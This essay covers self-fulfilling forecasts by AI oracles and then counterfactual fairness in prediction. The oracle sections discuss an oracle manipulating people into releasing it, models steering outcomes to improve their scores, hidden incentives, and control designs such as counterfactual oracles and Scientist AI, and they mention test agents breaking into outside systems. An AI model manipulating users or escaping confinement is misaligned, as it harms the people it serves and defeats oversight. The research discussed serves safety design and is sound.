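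Even with a trial, the principal still has to say which outcomes matter and for whom. An average can hide harm to a small group, so the researchers would need to report results for each group they care about. If the radiotherapy centre measured only survival in its trial, treating everyone would look just as good as treating only patients with fast-growing tumours. The centre would also have to measure side effects to find out that the second policy is better.

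## Predictors that can choose among several true forecasts

The radiotherapy centre had only a few treatments to compare, so it could ask for a separate prediction under each. When people react to the forecast itself, announcing a number is also a decision, and several numbers may each come true if announced. Knowing exactly how people will react narrows down the possible answers but may still leave more than one.

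AI safety researchers study this problem because some of them hope to make powerful AI safer by building it as an oracle, a system that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers. If its reward depends on what happens after it answers, it may learn to give answers that manipulate people, perhaps into releasing it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument that isolation offers little protection if an oracle is misaligned with its users. Even an oracle with no plan to escape can change events because people believe its answers.

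### One question with three true answers

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces a probability p, the startup succeeds with probability

g(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

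The bracketed terms make g(p) equal to p at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts comes true if announced. The one at 0.8 is unstable, because if the forecast is slightly off 0.8, the true chance is even further off in the same direction.

A self-consistent forecast has an expected squared loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09 for the three answers. Scoring the oracle on accuracy therefore rules out 0.8, but gives the oracle no reason to prefer a startup that will probably succeed to one that will probably fail. The table compares these answers with some that are not self-consistent.

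| Announced chance | True chance after the announcement | Expected squared loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.050 | infinite |
| 0.02 | 6% | 0.058 | 0.255 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.975 | 94% | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.050 | infinite |

Under squared loss, announcing that the startup will certainly fail and announcing that it will certainly succeed tie for the best score. Both announcements are false, but they score better than any true forecast, as the biased firm's exaggerated forecasts did. Under log loss, the penalty for false certainty has no limit, so the best announcement is a chance of success of about 0.975. Log loss favours success over failure because, in Heitzig's formula, people react more strongly to a change in the forecast near 0.9 than near 0.1. An engineer who switched from one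 loss to the other for technical reasons could unknowingly determine whether the startup succeeds.

### Why the best score may not go to a true forecast

Squared loss and log loss are not only proper but strictly proper scoring rules, which means that any report other than the true probability does worse on average. For a yes-or-no event, a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery shows that every proper rule comes from a convex curve G. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected score is

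S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

This is the height at q of the line that touches the curve at p. A convex curve never falls below such a line, so the forecaster does best by reporting p = q, which picks the line that touches the curve at q. If the score is negative squared loss, G(p) = −p(1 − p).

The argument assumes that q stays put when p changes. If the true probability is instead f(p), a small increase in the forecast changes the expected score at the rate

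G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p).

At a self-consistent forecast, the left-hand term is zero, but the right-hand term usually is not. It is zero only if a small change in the forecast does not affect the outcome, or if the curve is flat at that point, as it is at one half under squared loss. For the startup, the oracle's score changes with its forecast at a rate of about −0.4 at 0.1 and +0.6 at 0.9, so the oracle can raise its score by moving from either forecast towards the nearer extreme.

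Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem is general. They call a forecast honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they construct a case where only one forecast is self-consistent and a different forecast scores better. They also prove that if the reaction f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

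The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. Suppose that changing a forecast by some amount never changes the true probability by more than L times that amount. Under squared loss, the best-scoring forecast for a yes-or-no event then satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L|p − 1/2|.

The biased firm's optimal model reaches this limit exactly. Its influence was 0.25 and it forecast 0.70 for group A, so its error could be at most 0.05, and the true rate was 0.65. With an influence of 0.2, the error could be as large as 10 percentage points under squared loss, but only about 4.5 under log loss.

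Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, and it exceeded about 0.14 in a quarter of them. These are toy models, so the figures are not estimates of a real oracle's error, but they suggest that the errors need not be small.

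For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, but it has to reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. This would be like paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can remove the error. Even the special rules still score some true forecasts higher than others. A self-consistent forecast p scores G(p), and G is convex, so the best score goes to either the lowest or the highest self-consistent forecast.

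The researchers therefore consider training methods that hold the outcome fixed while improving the forecast. These include repeated retraining, some kinds of online learning, and prediction markets in which each trader is small. Under suitable conditions, all of them lead to self-consistent or nearly self-consistent forecasts, and none rewards the model for choosing one self-consistent forecast over another.

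The first forecast then determines which true forecast the oracle settles on. If the startup's oracle first announces 0.4 and keeps updating to the chance that results from its last forecast, its forecasts fall to 0.31, 0.23 and eventually 0.1. If it starts at 0.85, they rise to 0.9. The model has no incentive to prefer failure or success, but its arbitrary first guess makes one of them likely.

### Whether a model would learn to steer

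A model may not steer even if steering would improve its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three conditions. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner behaves that way.

An oracle trained only on records of past startups has an incentive to make success or failure more certain, but training may not reveal it, because the oracle's announcements had no effect on those records. If its developers then deploy several versions and keep the one with the lowest loss, they will tend to keep one whose announcements make outcomes predictable. Heitzig cites this work when suggesting that a system could acquire a hidden preference for worlds that are easier to predict.

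Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that the incentive is hidden from a model, because the model may fail to pursue a revealed incentive by chance, or because it has too little capacity or training. Krueger and colleagues therefore built very simple test environments, where they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive its training revealed.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

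Armstrong and O'Rourke propose removing the incentive with a counterfactual oracle. On a small, random share of occasions, called erasures, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system rewards the oracle with a proper score once the outcome is known. On all other occasions, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Only unread answers can earn a reward, so the oracle does best by reporting what would happen if nobody read its answer. That outcome does not depend on the answer, so only one forecast is correct.

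They tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that nobody read, but not on those that people did read. A prediction of 10.5 for this company would have been self-consistent, since it would have led to a profit of 10.5 when read, but the training did not push the network towards it.

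Heitzig objects that anyone who reads the answer knows its premise is false. In the startup example, the chance of success with no forecast is 40%. A counterfactual oracle would answer 40%, and once the founder and her investors read this, the chance would fall to 31%. The oracle has no discretion over the answer, but the answer still changes the outcome in a direction nobody chose.

The objection is weaker when the question is about a danger. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prove false because someone acted on them. Knowing what would happen without a warning is useful to them. The paper also describes a version in which erasures occur only in the world model the system uses for planning, so operators do not have to withhold real answers.

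The original design also has practical limits. The automatic scorer must be able to check the answer and must be safe from manipulation. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to give the treatment and record the result even when nobody has seen the forecast. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased, because the first oracle's best answer would then depend on how they react to the second answer.

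Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can give only answers from a short list that its operators consider safe. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to release it. But people still read its answers, so an oracle that could tell the founder only "success" or "failure" might make whichever one it predicts likely. They advise against asking such an oracle any question where naming an unlikely outcome could make it likely.

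### Training that takes no account of consequences

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system called Scientist AI. Its Predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed set of evidence. Separate code, called the scaffold, decides which estimates to release. The Predictor can forecast what will happen if the scaffold releases a certain answer, but its training must not reward it for making anything happen. The main requirements are:

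- The data must separate facts from claims. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, a company's statement that its product is safe counts as evidence that the company said so, and the product's safety remains an open question.
- The training loss must be lowest only when the Predictor's answers match the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follows from a prior and the evidence.
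- Developers must not reward, rank or select a Predictor for the effects of releasing its answers. This rules out choosing between versions by their accuracy after deployment.
- The Predictor must treat a released answer as an intervention, something the system does to the world, and nothing that follows may feed back into the same training run.

Later outcomes can still enter the data for a future training run, so a model's forecasts may help shape the data that trains its successor. However, no run rewards a model for doing this.

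Bengio and colleagues also formalize the ban on rewarding consequences as a property they call consequence-invariance. Training has this property if relabelling future events, while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, doesn't change how training moves from one Predictor to the next. They prove that such relabelling doesn't affect the exact posterior.

In one of their examples, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. Any forecast that gives an upward move a chance between 25% and 75% makes itself true. A predictor could therefore push the number towards +10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above 10, and every forecast would be correct. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because up and down are mirror images in this world and any pull towards +10 would have to come with an equal pull towards −10. It could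 still hold the number near 0, which is its own mirror image. The startup's success and failure are probably not mirror images, since people react differently to good and bad forecasts, so the symmetry may not help much in answering the founder's question.

The main safety theorem is about harm that requires many coordinated errors. The designers specify a harmful event, and a Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, even with the scaffold's safety checks, would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen amount. At every stage of training,

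probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with similar loss. C is the most that training can multiply this share. The theorem assumes that C is finite, and given this, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. The theorem is reassuring only if both numbers are small. The researchers argue that they are but do not prove it, and neither number can be computed directly in practice.

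To illustrate why R should be small, they imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. The chatbot would do the specified harm only if the Predictor misjudged 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10 to the power −20,000. This calculation depends on independence, which the theorem does not assume. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. They accept in the appendix that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the errors they need lie in directions that the loss barely penalises.

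The scaffold chooses which forecast to announce after the Predictor is trained. For each possible forecast q, the Predictor estimates the chance of success if q were announced, and the scaffold searches for a q that equals the resulting estimate. If several do, the scaffold must choose among them using explicit criteria that people can audit. If none does, it can announce the q closest to its corresponding estimate.

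The suggested criteria include calibration on past data and a lower predicted chance of harm. Calibration would not distinguish between the startup's three answers, since each would come true. If the designers counted the startup's failure as the harm, the scaffold would choose 0.9. If they were more worried about investors overinvesting in a risky venture, it might choose 0.1. The people who define harm, rather than the Predictor, therefore have a great deal of discretion. Bengio and colleagues say that humans should make this choice, and they do not try to make it themselves.

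Their argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or interactions between several Predictors. It does not show that the evidence is good enough for the posterior to identify every hazard, or that an agent built around the Predictor would be safe. The paper sets out requirements but does not report a trained system. After AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems, Lu and Bengio recommended combining Scientist AI with independent checks, monitoring and limits on what agents can access.

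### Answering with a range

Heitzig accepts that a forecast will influence people, since they ask for it to learn something they can act on. Heitzig aims to stop the oracle from choosing among true answers by having it report a set of probabilities selected by a rule fixed in advance.

If the only requirement is that the true chance end up in the set, the oracle still has to choose, because a set containing only 0.1 passes and so does one containing only 0.9. The full range from 0 to 1 always passes but gives no information. Heitzig's stricter condition considers every way of reading the answer, because someone who hears several values may settle on just some of them. Each reading must lead to a chance within the set, and every value in the set must result from at least one reading.

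To find the smallest such set, the oracle starts with the chance of success if it gives no answer, which is 0.4 for the startup. It then adds to the set the chance of success if people heard 0.4. At each further step, it considers every selection of values from the set so far and adds the chances that would follow if people heard that selection, until nothing new appears. In some cases this takes infinitely many steps, and the set must also include the values that the steps approach. Adding values never removes possible reactions, so a theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest set exists, called the least fixed point. If announcements have no effect, this set contains only the ordinary forecast.

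The result can have gaps, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be unbroken intervals. Suppose that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, that small changes in the forecast have small effects, and that the reaction to a range always falls within the reactions to its individual values. The answer is the interval between the chance of success with no forecast and the self-consistent forecast that repeated updating would reach from there. The startup's chance with no forecast is 40%, and updating from there leads to 10%, so the oracle reports 10% to 40%.

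This answer leaves out 80% and 90% because the starting chance is below 80%. With a starting chance of 85%, the oracle would have reported 85% to 90%. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that someone who starts at 40% would never arrive at the higher forecasts, but also offers a version that includes every self-consistent forecast. In an example where ambiguity unsettles the founder, that version gives 10% to 90%, and the startup ends up with a 41% chance. The designers have to choose between the two versions, but their choice then settles which forecasts the oracle reports.

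The oracle must also estimate how people would react to many ranges it will never announce, but it can learn only from the outcome of the one it announces. Heitzig leaves open how to train it to make these estimates.

Heitzig suggests that Scientist AI's scaffold could use the rule to break ties, although the rule gives a set of forecasts and the scaffold releases only one. A set could also make the safety checks more cautious if the scaffold blocked or referred any action whose highest estimated risk across the set was too great.

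The interval rule leaves the founder much worse off than a rule against failure. A scaffold that tries to avoid failure announces 90%, and the startup then has a 90% chance of success. If the oracle instead announces an interval of 10% to 40%, Heitzig's conditions imply a chance between 10% and 31%. The chance would have been 40% if the oracle had said nothing. The interval keeps the designers' preferences out of the forecast, but it lowers the startup's chance of success compared with not asking the oracle at all.

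## Counterfactual fairness: the same prediction had the person belonged to another group

A model can repeat an injustice even if nobody reacts to its forecasts, as the biased firm's promotion model does. The firm might ask the model's builder to remove the effect of group membership from the predictions, but someone first has to state what that effect is. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed a precise test, under which a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group.

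### Computing what would have happened

The test needs an account of how group membership affects a person's other features. Kusner and colleagues use structural causal models, a framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. In such a model, each observed variable has one equation that gives its value in terms of its causes and unobserved background factors. The model is usually drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged.

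Suppose that applicants to a college take a test, and that worse schooling costs every member of group B 10 points. If G is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, the equation for the score is

score = ability − 10G.

Ability is a background factor here, and it has the same distribution in both groups. To find out how a member of B who scored 70 would have done as a member of A, the builder takes three steps:

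1. Infer the background factors from what is known about the person. An applicant from B who scored 70 must have an ability of 80.
2. Change the attribute, in this case by setting G to 0.
3. Recompute whatever depends on the attribute. The score becomes 80.

A counterfactually fair model therefore has to give this applicant the same prediction as a member of A who scored 80. It can give different predictions for an applicant from A and an applicant from B who both scored 70, because the one from B has more ability.

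The facts usually do not determine the background factors exactly. If luck also affects the score, we can infer only how probable each possible ability is. Suppose ability averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and luck adds an error with the same standard deviation. If both are normally distributed, the applicant from B probably has an ability of about 75, give or take 7.

### The definition and the training method

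Let Ŷ(g) be the prediction a person would get if an intervention set their group to g. For someone whose actual group is g and whose actual features are x, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies

P(Ŷ(g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(g′) = y | X = x, G = g)

for every prediction y and every other group g′. Both sides describe the same person, so the definition protects individuals and not just averages. A lender could penalise half of its female applicants and favour the other half by the same amount, and sex would then have no average effect on its predictions.

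Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor passes the test if it uses only variables that the attribute does not cause, directly or through other variables. Those variables stay the same when the attribute is changed, so the prediction does too. A predictor can also pass if it uses variables that the attribute affects, provided the effects cancel out, as they do for score + 10G in the college example.

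The training method, FairLearning, follows from this result. For each past case, the builder uses the causal model to draw several plausible values of the background factors. The builder then fits an ordinary model that predicts the label from the drawn values and any features the attribute does not cause. For a new person, the builder draws values again and averages the predictions.

The method takes the causal model as given. A cautious builder could use only observed features that the protected attribute does not cause, but for race or sex there may be none. Otherwise the builder has to assume more. For example, the builder might assume that an unobserved quantity, such as knowledge, affects several scores. Another option is to assume that each score is the sum of a part that race and sex explain and an independent error, and to use the error as the predictor's input.

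Some later methods keep all the features and combine a person's results under every possible group, so the combined result is the same whichever group the person belongs to. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to prediction sets, which are built to contain the true label with a chosen probability. The method needs no retraining, but it still needs a causal model to work out what the person's features would have been in another group.

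### Red cars

A car insurer wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. If the insurer charges extra for red cars, it will overcharge members of that group.

Kusner and colleagues use this case to show why deleting the attribute is not enough. In a simple version, a driver's liking for red is R = G + U, where U is aggressiveness, with variance 1, and G is 1 for half of the drivers and 0 for the other half. The accident rate, in suitable units, is U. The best linear prediction from R alone has slope 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so drivers with G = 1 get a prediction 0.8 higher than equally aggressive drivers with G = 0. If the insurer includes group membership, the best prediction becomes R − G, which equals U.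 Without it, the model cannot separate how much of a driver's liking for red comes from aggressiveness and how much comes from group.

Including the attribute works here only because the attribute has no effect on accidents. Kusner and colleagues consider a university that predicts how well its students will do after graduation, when discrimination affects both their grades and their later success. A regression on grades and gender would capture the effect of discrimination along with the effect of talent. To be counterfactually fair, the university has to estimate talent and predict from that alone.

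### The law-school experiment

The main experiment used survey data on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from college grades and entrance exam scores. They believed that race and sex had biased all three. They trained four predictors on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest, measuring error as the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual grades.

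| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, exam score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades and exam score | 0.894 |
| Fair K | An inferred level of knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | The parts of college grades and exam score that race and sex do not explain | 0.918 |

Fair Add's error is about 5% higher than Full's, and Fair K's is about 6% higher. The researchers also simulated the students' data with a different race or sex. Full's predictions shifted when race changed but not when sex did, since sex had little effect on grades and exam scores in the fitted model. Unaware showed a similar pattern but came closer to counterfactual fairness. The simulation assumed the same causal model that Fair K relies on, so it can't show that any of these predictors is fair to real students.

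The rise in error is hard to interpret because the test labels are first-year grades, which the researchers themselves consider biased. Suppose law-school grades, like the college's test scores, equal ability for group A and ability minus 10 for group B, and the groups are the same size. A model that uses both ability and group can predict every grade perfectly. The best model that uses only ability predicts ability minus 5, so it is wrong by 5 points for everyone, but it ranks all the students correctly by ability, which the first model doesn't. Its lower accuracy comes entirely from not reproducing the 10-point penalty, which a principal who wanted a measure of ability would want left out.

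But the 10 points might reflect a real gap in preparation, in which case the fair model would leave out information that a tutor could use to choose whom to help. The difference between Fair K and Fair Add suggests that part of the error is unrelated to either explanation. Both models are meant to exclude the effects of race and sex, but Fair Add's stronger assumptions let it extract more information from the same records.

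### Is it demographic parity in disguise?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that causal modeling adds little. A builder can check demographic parity (equal distributions of predictions across groups) without a causal model. If a prediction depends only on background factors that are independent of group, it satisfies parity. Conversely, they take any predictor that satisfies parity, define its predictions as the background factor, and have a new predictor output that factor, which makes the new predictor counterfactually fair by construction.

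Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the claim that the two criteria are equivalent. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, agrees that it implies demographic parity in the simplest causal models but not in others. For example, a firm that used to hire mostly men may have more men among its older employees. Sex does not cause age, so a prediction based on age alone is counterfactually fair, but its distribution differs between men and women.

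Silva mainly disputes the converse, that a model satisfying parity must be counterfactually fair. A number can be independent of group without being a cause of anyone's test score. Suppose that scores are normally distributed in each group, and that a model reports how many standard deviations an applicant is above the mean of their own group. This model always satisfies parity. If people would keep their rank in the other group, an applicant one standard deviation above the mean of A would get the same prediction in B. But if the correlation between the scores a person would get in the two groups is only 0.5, that applicant would on average be half a standard deviation above the mean of B, and the prediction would usually change.

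The dispute depends partly on who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter state that they start from a predictor and build a model to suit it. Anyone free to do that can make any predictor with parity pass, so the criterion adds nothing to parity. If the principal fixes the causal model beforehand, the criterion rules out many predictors that satisfy parity. Still, in Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments, two simple methods that preserve people's ranks within their groups did better than existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. A principal who is confident that people would keep their ranks in another group may not need anything more elaborate.

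*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) assumes that ability is independent of group, that it can be worked out from a person's features and group together, and that any remaining luck is redrawn in the counterfactual. Under these assumptions, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if, among people of equal ability, its predictions have the same distribution in every group. This is stricter than overall parity, which a college could satisfy by giving high scores to equal proportions of men and women while choosing the ablest men and the least able women.

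The builder can then compute the best fair prediction by ranking a student's original prediction among those of students with the same ability and group, finding the prediction at that rank in each group, and averaging the results. But the builder has to know how to determine ability from the features. Redrawing the luck also means assuming a particular relationship between a person's results in the two groups.

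### Causal models that the data cannot separate

Nobody observes the same applicant as a member of both groups, so no amount of data can reveal the correlation in Silva's example. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) explains more generally that different structural equations can predict the same result for every experiment and still imply different counterfactuals. Kusner and colleagues accept this and describe the untestable parts of a causal model as conjectures, which builders should revise when new evidence contradicts them.

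Some of these conjectures can hurt the people the criterion is supposed to protect. Silva discusses an objection from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic about law-school applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Those who manage to apply are probably exceptional, but a causal model that matches people by rank among applicants would assume that a typical one would have been only an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that the builder can require the model to assume that nobody would have scored lower without the disability. If the prediction also rises with both the actual and the counterfactual score, a disabled applicant never gets a lower prediction than a non-disabled applicant with the same actual score. How much higher the disabled applicant's prediction should be still depends on how people came to apply, which the applicants' records do not show.

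When experts disagree about the causal model, the principal might try to combine their views. Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, explain why voting on each arrow can fail. Suppose that three experts draw these graphs:

- schooling → health → income
- health → income → schooling
- income → schooling → health

Two of the three experts vote for each of the arrows from schooling to health, from health to income and from income to schooling, but together the arrows form a loop, which a causal graph of this kind cannot contain. Zennaro and Ivanovska cite a theorem showing that, with three or more variables, no rule for combining experts' graphs can at once accept every set of loop-free graphs, always return a loop-free graph, decide on each arrow using only the votes for and against it, and avoid copying one expert.

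Their solution is to consider the arrows in order of their distance from the prediction and leave out any that would complete a loop. They also remove the protected attributes and everything those attributes affect. The resulting predictor is counterfactually fair according to the combined graph, but may not be according to every expert. For instance, if a majority rejects an arrow from sex to coursework, the predictor may use coursework, and the expert who drew the arrow will consider the predictor unfair. Kusner and colleagues also mention requiring approximate fairness under several competing models at once, which protects only against the disagreements the builder thought to include.

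### Effects that the principal accepts

In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of the women. Within departments, the gap vanished or slightly favoured women, who had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in this example, if there is no unobserved confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, meaning equal admission rates for men and women. The university would therefore violate counterfactual fairness even if every department treated men and women alike.

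Kusner and colleagues offer a path-specific version for such cases. The principal lists the causal paths it considers unfair, and the prediction must stay the same when the attribute changes along those paths only. If the principal regards the choice of department as the applicant's own, the builder holds that choice at its actual value and changes the applicant's sex along every other path.

The 10-point penalty in the college example could also have more than one cause. Suppose worse schooling lowers the scores of B's members by 6 points because it leaves them less prepared, and by 4 points because it deprives them of coaching for the test. A college might accept the effect of preparation, which matters for its courses, but not the effect of coaching. It would then treat the applicant who scored 70 as if the score were 74, rather than 80 as under the original criterion.

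The path-specific version requires the college to estimate how the 10 points divide between preparation and coaching, which is harder than estimating their total. The college must also decide whether to accept a gap in preparation that may itself come from unequal schools. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), the procedure still switches race on and off at the top of a causal diagram and differs only in which effects it keeps.

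### Whether anyone can switch a person's race

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that switching a person's race makes no sense, even in principle. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat a white man. Kohler-Hausmann holds that practices such as slavery, segregation and immigration law created racial categories, and that those categories shape what a person's other traits mean. On this view, a person's race could not change while the rest of the person stayed the same.

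Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, which means each arrow stands for a mechanism that someone could in principle change without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. A graph could have an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", but Mass is part of what Catholicism is, not a separate event that it causes. If all Catholics replaced Mass with a Saturday service at a temple, the category itself would change. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means as a social status, so the Berkeley graph wrongly shows choice of department as an effect of sex.

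Counterfactual fairness avoids part of this objection because it lets test scores and grades change along with the attribute, rather than holding the rest of the person fixed. But it still requires something that stays the same, such as ability, and a boundary between the attribute and its effects.

Defenders of causal models have tried to replace race with something easier to vary. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* identifies two such proposals. One varies a decision maker's perception of race, and the other treats race as a cluster and varies its components. The perception view suits experiments with job applications, such as one in which CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. It is less useful for the law-school data, because a student's grades reflect years of schooling, not only how an admissions officer perceives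 the student. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) have since questioned whether the effect of perceived race is the same as discrimination.

Kusner and colleagues defend the original idea as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even though all of them together are not. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed reply in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They use the example of a bird that pecks at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, one can say it did so because the object was crimson or because it was red, and both are true at different levels of detail. They treat race as the coarser description of many finer facts about a person and their society. Changing someone's race then means changing some of those finer facts, which is why one cannot change race alone.

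This seems to me a good answer to the claim that causal models cannot represent race at all. It does not make the criterion easier to apply, because the modeller now has to state which finer facts make up race, and different answers can lead to different verdicts on the same decision. In a model that screens job applications, the modeller would have to decide whether a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, is part of race or a separate qualification. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that most social categories allow such counterfactuals, and ask anyone who uses them to make these choices and value judgments explicit.

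### When the attribute affects the real outcome

Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, describes a transport department that predicts accident rates to decide who gets a driving licence. The department measures driving ability, which a severe visual impairment reduces. The impairment is a disability and therefore a protected attribute, and an applicant who has it would have got a better prediction without it. The prediction is therefore not counterfactually fair, but few people would call it unfair. Beigang concludes that a prediction can be fair without being counterfactually fair.

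Beigang's alternative is to require only that the attribute affect the prediction no more than it affects the outcome. This gives the right result for the driver, but it would also allow the biased firm's original model, whose predictions differ between the groups by exactly as much as the promotion rates do. The rule excludes only models that exaggerate an attribute's effect, so a model that accurately reproduces an unjust effect passes. A path-specific criterion gives the right result in both cases if the department permits the path through driving ability and the firm forbids the one through its supervisors' bias.

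Silva raises a harder case, in which an unjust path leads to a real risk. A business owner applies for a loan in a town where customers avoid businesses owned by people of the applicant's ethnicity. A counterfactually fair forecast gives weight to how the business would do without this prejudice, but the owner has to repay the loan in the town as it is. Silva suggests that a bank could use an ordinary forecast to screen out extreme cases and the fair one to rank everyone else, while governments or charities share the cost of failures. Kusner and colleagues add that fair lending might weaken the prejudice over time, but they do not measure this. Without an arrangement like Silva's, the applicants whom the fair forecast was meant to help may bear part of the loss if their businesses fail.

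### When the criterion leads to a lottery

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a college builds such criteria into its admissions rule. The college has a limited number of places and sees only each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both scores and preparation, and better-prepared students are more likely to graduate. Everyone with a say in the rule wants more graduates, differing only in how much they also value admitting applicants from an underrepresented group.

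In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best rule that satisfied counterfactual fairness gave every applicant the same chance of admission, regardless of test score. The best rule under a path-specific version, which banned only the effect of opportunities on test scores, did the same.

Some applicant has the highest chance of admission. The criterion requires this chance to equal the average chance over all the scores the applicant might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every chance in it equals the maximum. So if the applicant could have had any score in the other group, everyone in that group must have the same chance as the applicant. Applying the argument in the opposite direction extends this to all applicants.

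For example, suppose that 100 people from each group apply for 100 places, that 60 from group A and 40 from group B would graduate if admitted, and that the test identifies them perfectly. A lottery admits about 50 from each group, and about 50 of those students graduate. If the college instead admitted the top 48 from A and the top 52 from B, 88 would graduate. The college would have more graduates and more students from B than under the lottery, so everyone who values either of these and dislikes neither would prefer this policy.

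Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, given any rule that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness, the college could adopt another rule that all such decision makers would prefer. The same is true of some criteria about the effects of decisions, such as one that requires equal admission rates across races both among applicants who would graduate if admitted and among those who would not. A criterion meant to protect group B can reduce both the number of its members who get in and the number of students who graduate, though some applicants still benefit, as people with low scores do under a lottery.

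The lottery result has an exception. If switching groups would change everyone's score by the same amount, the college can use different cut-offs instead, such as 80 for members of A and 70 for members of B in the earlier example. The Fair Add predictor in the law-school experiment assumes such constant shifts. More generally, the argument for the lottery fails if a person's actual score determines what they would have scored in the other group, and Guldogan and colleagues note that research on counterfactual fairness commonly assumes something similar. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare, because race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. The criterion therefore seems most useful under causal assumptions that are unlikely to be exactly true.

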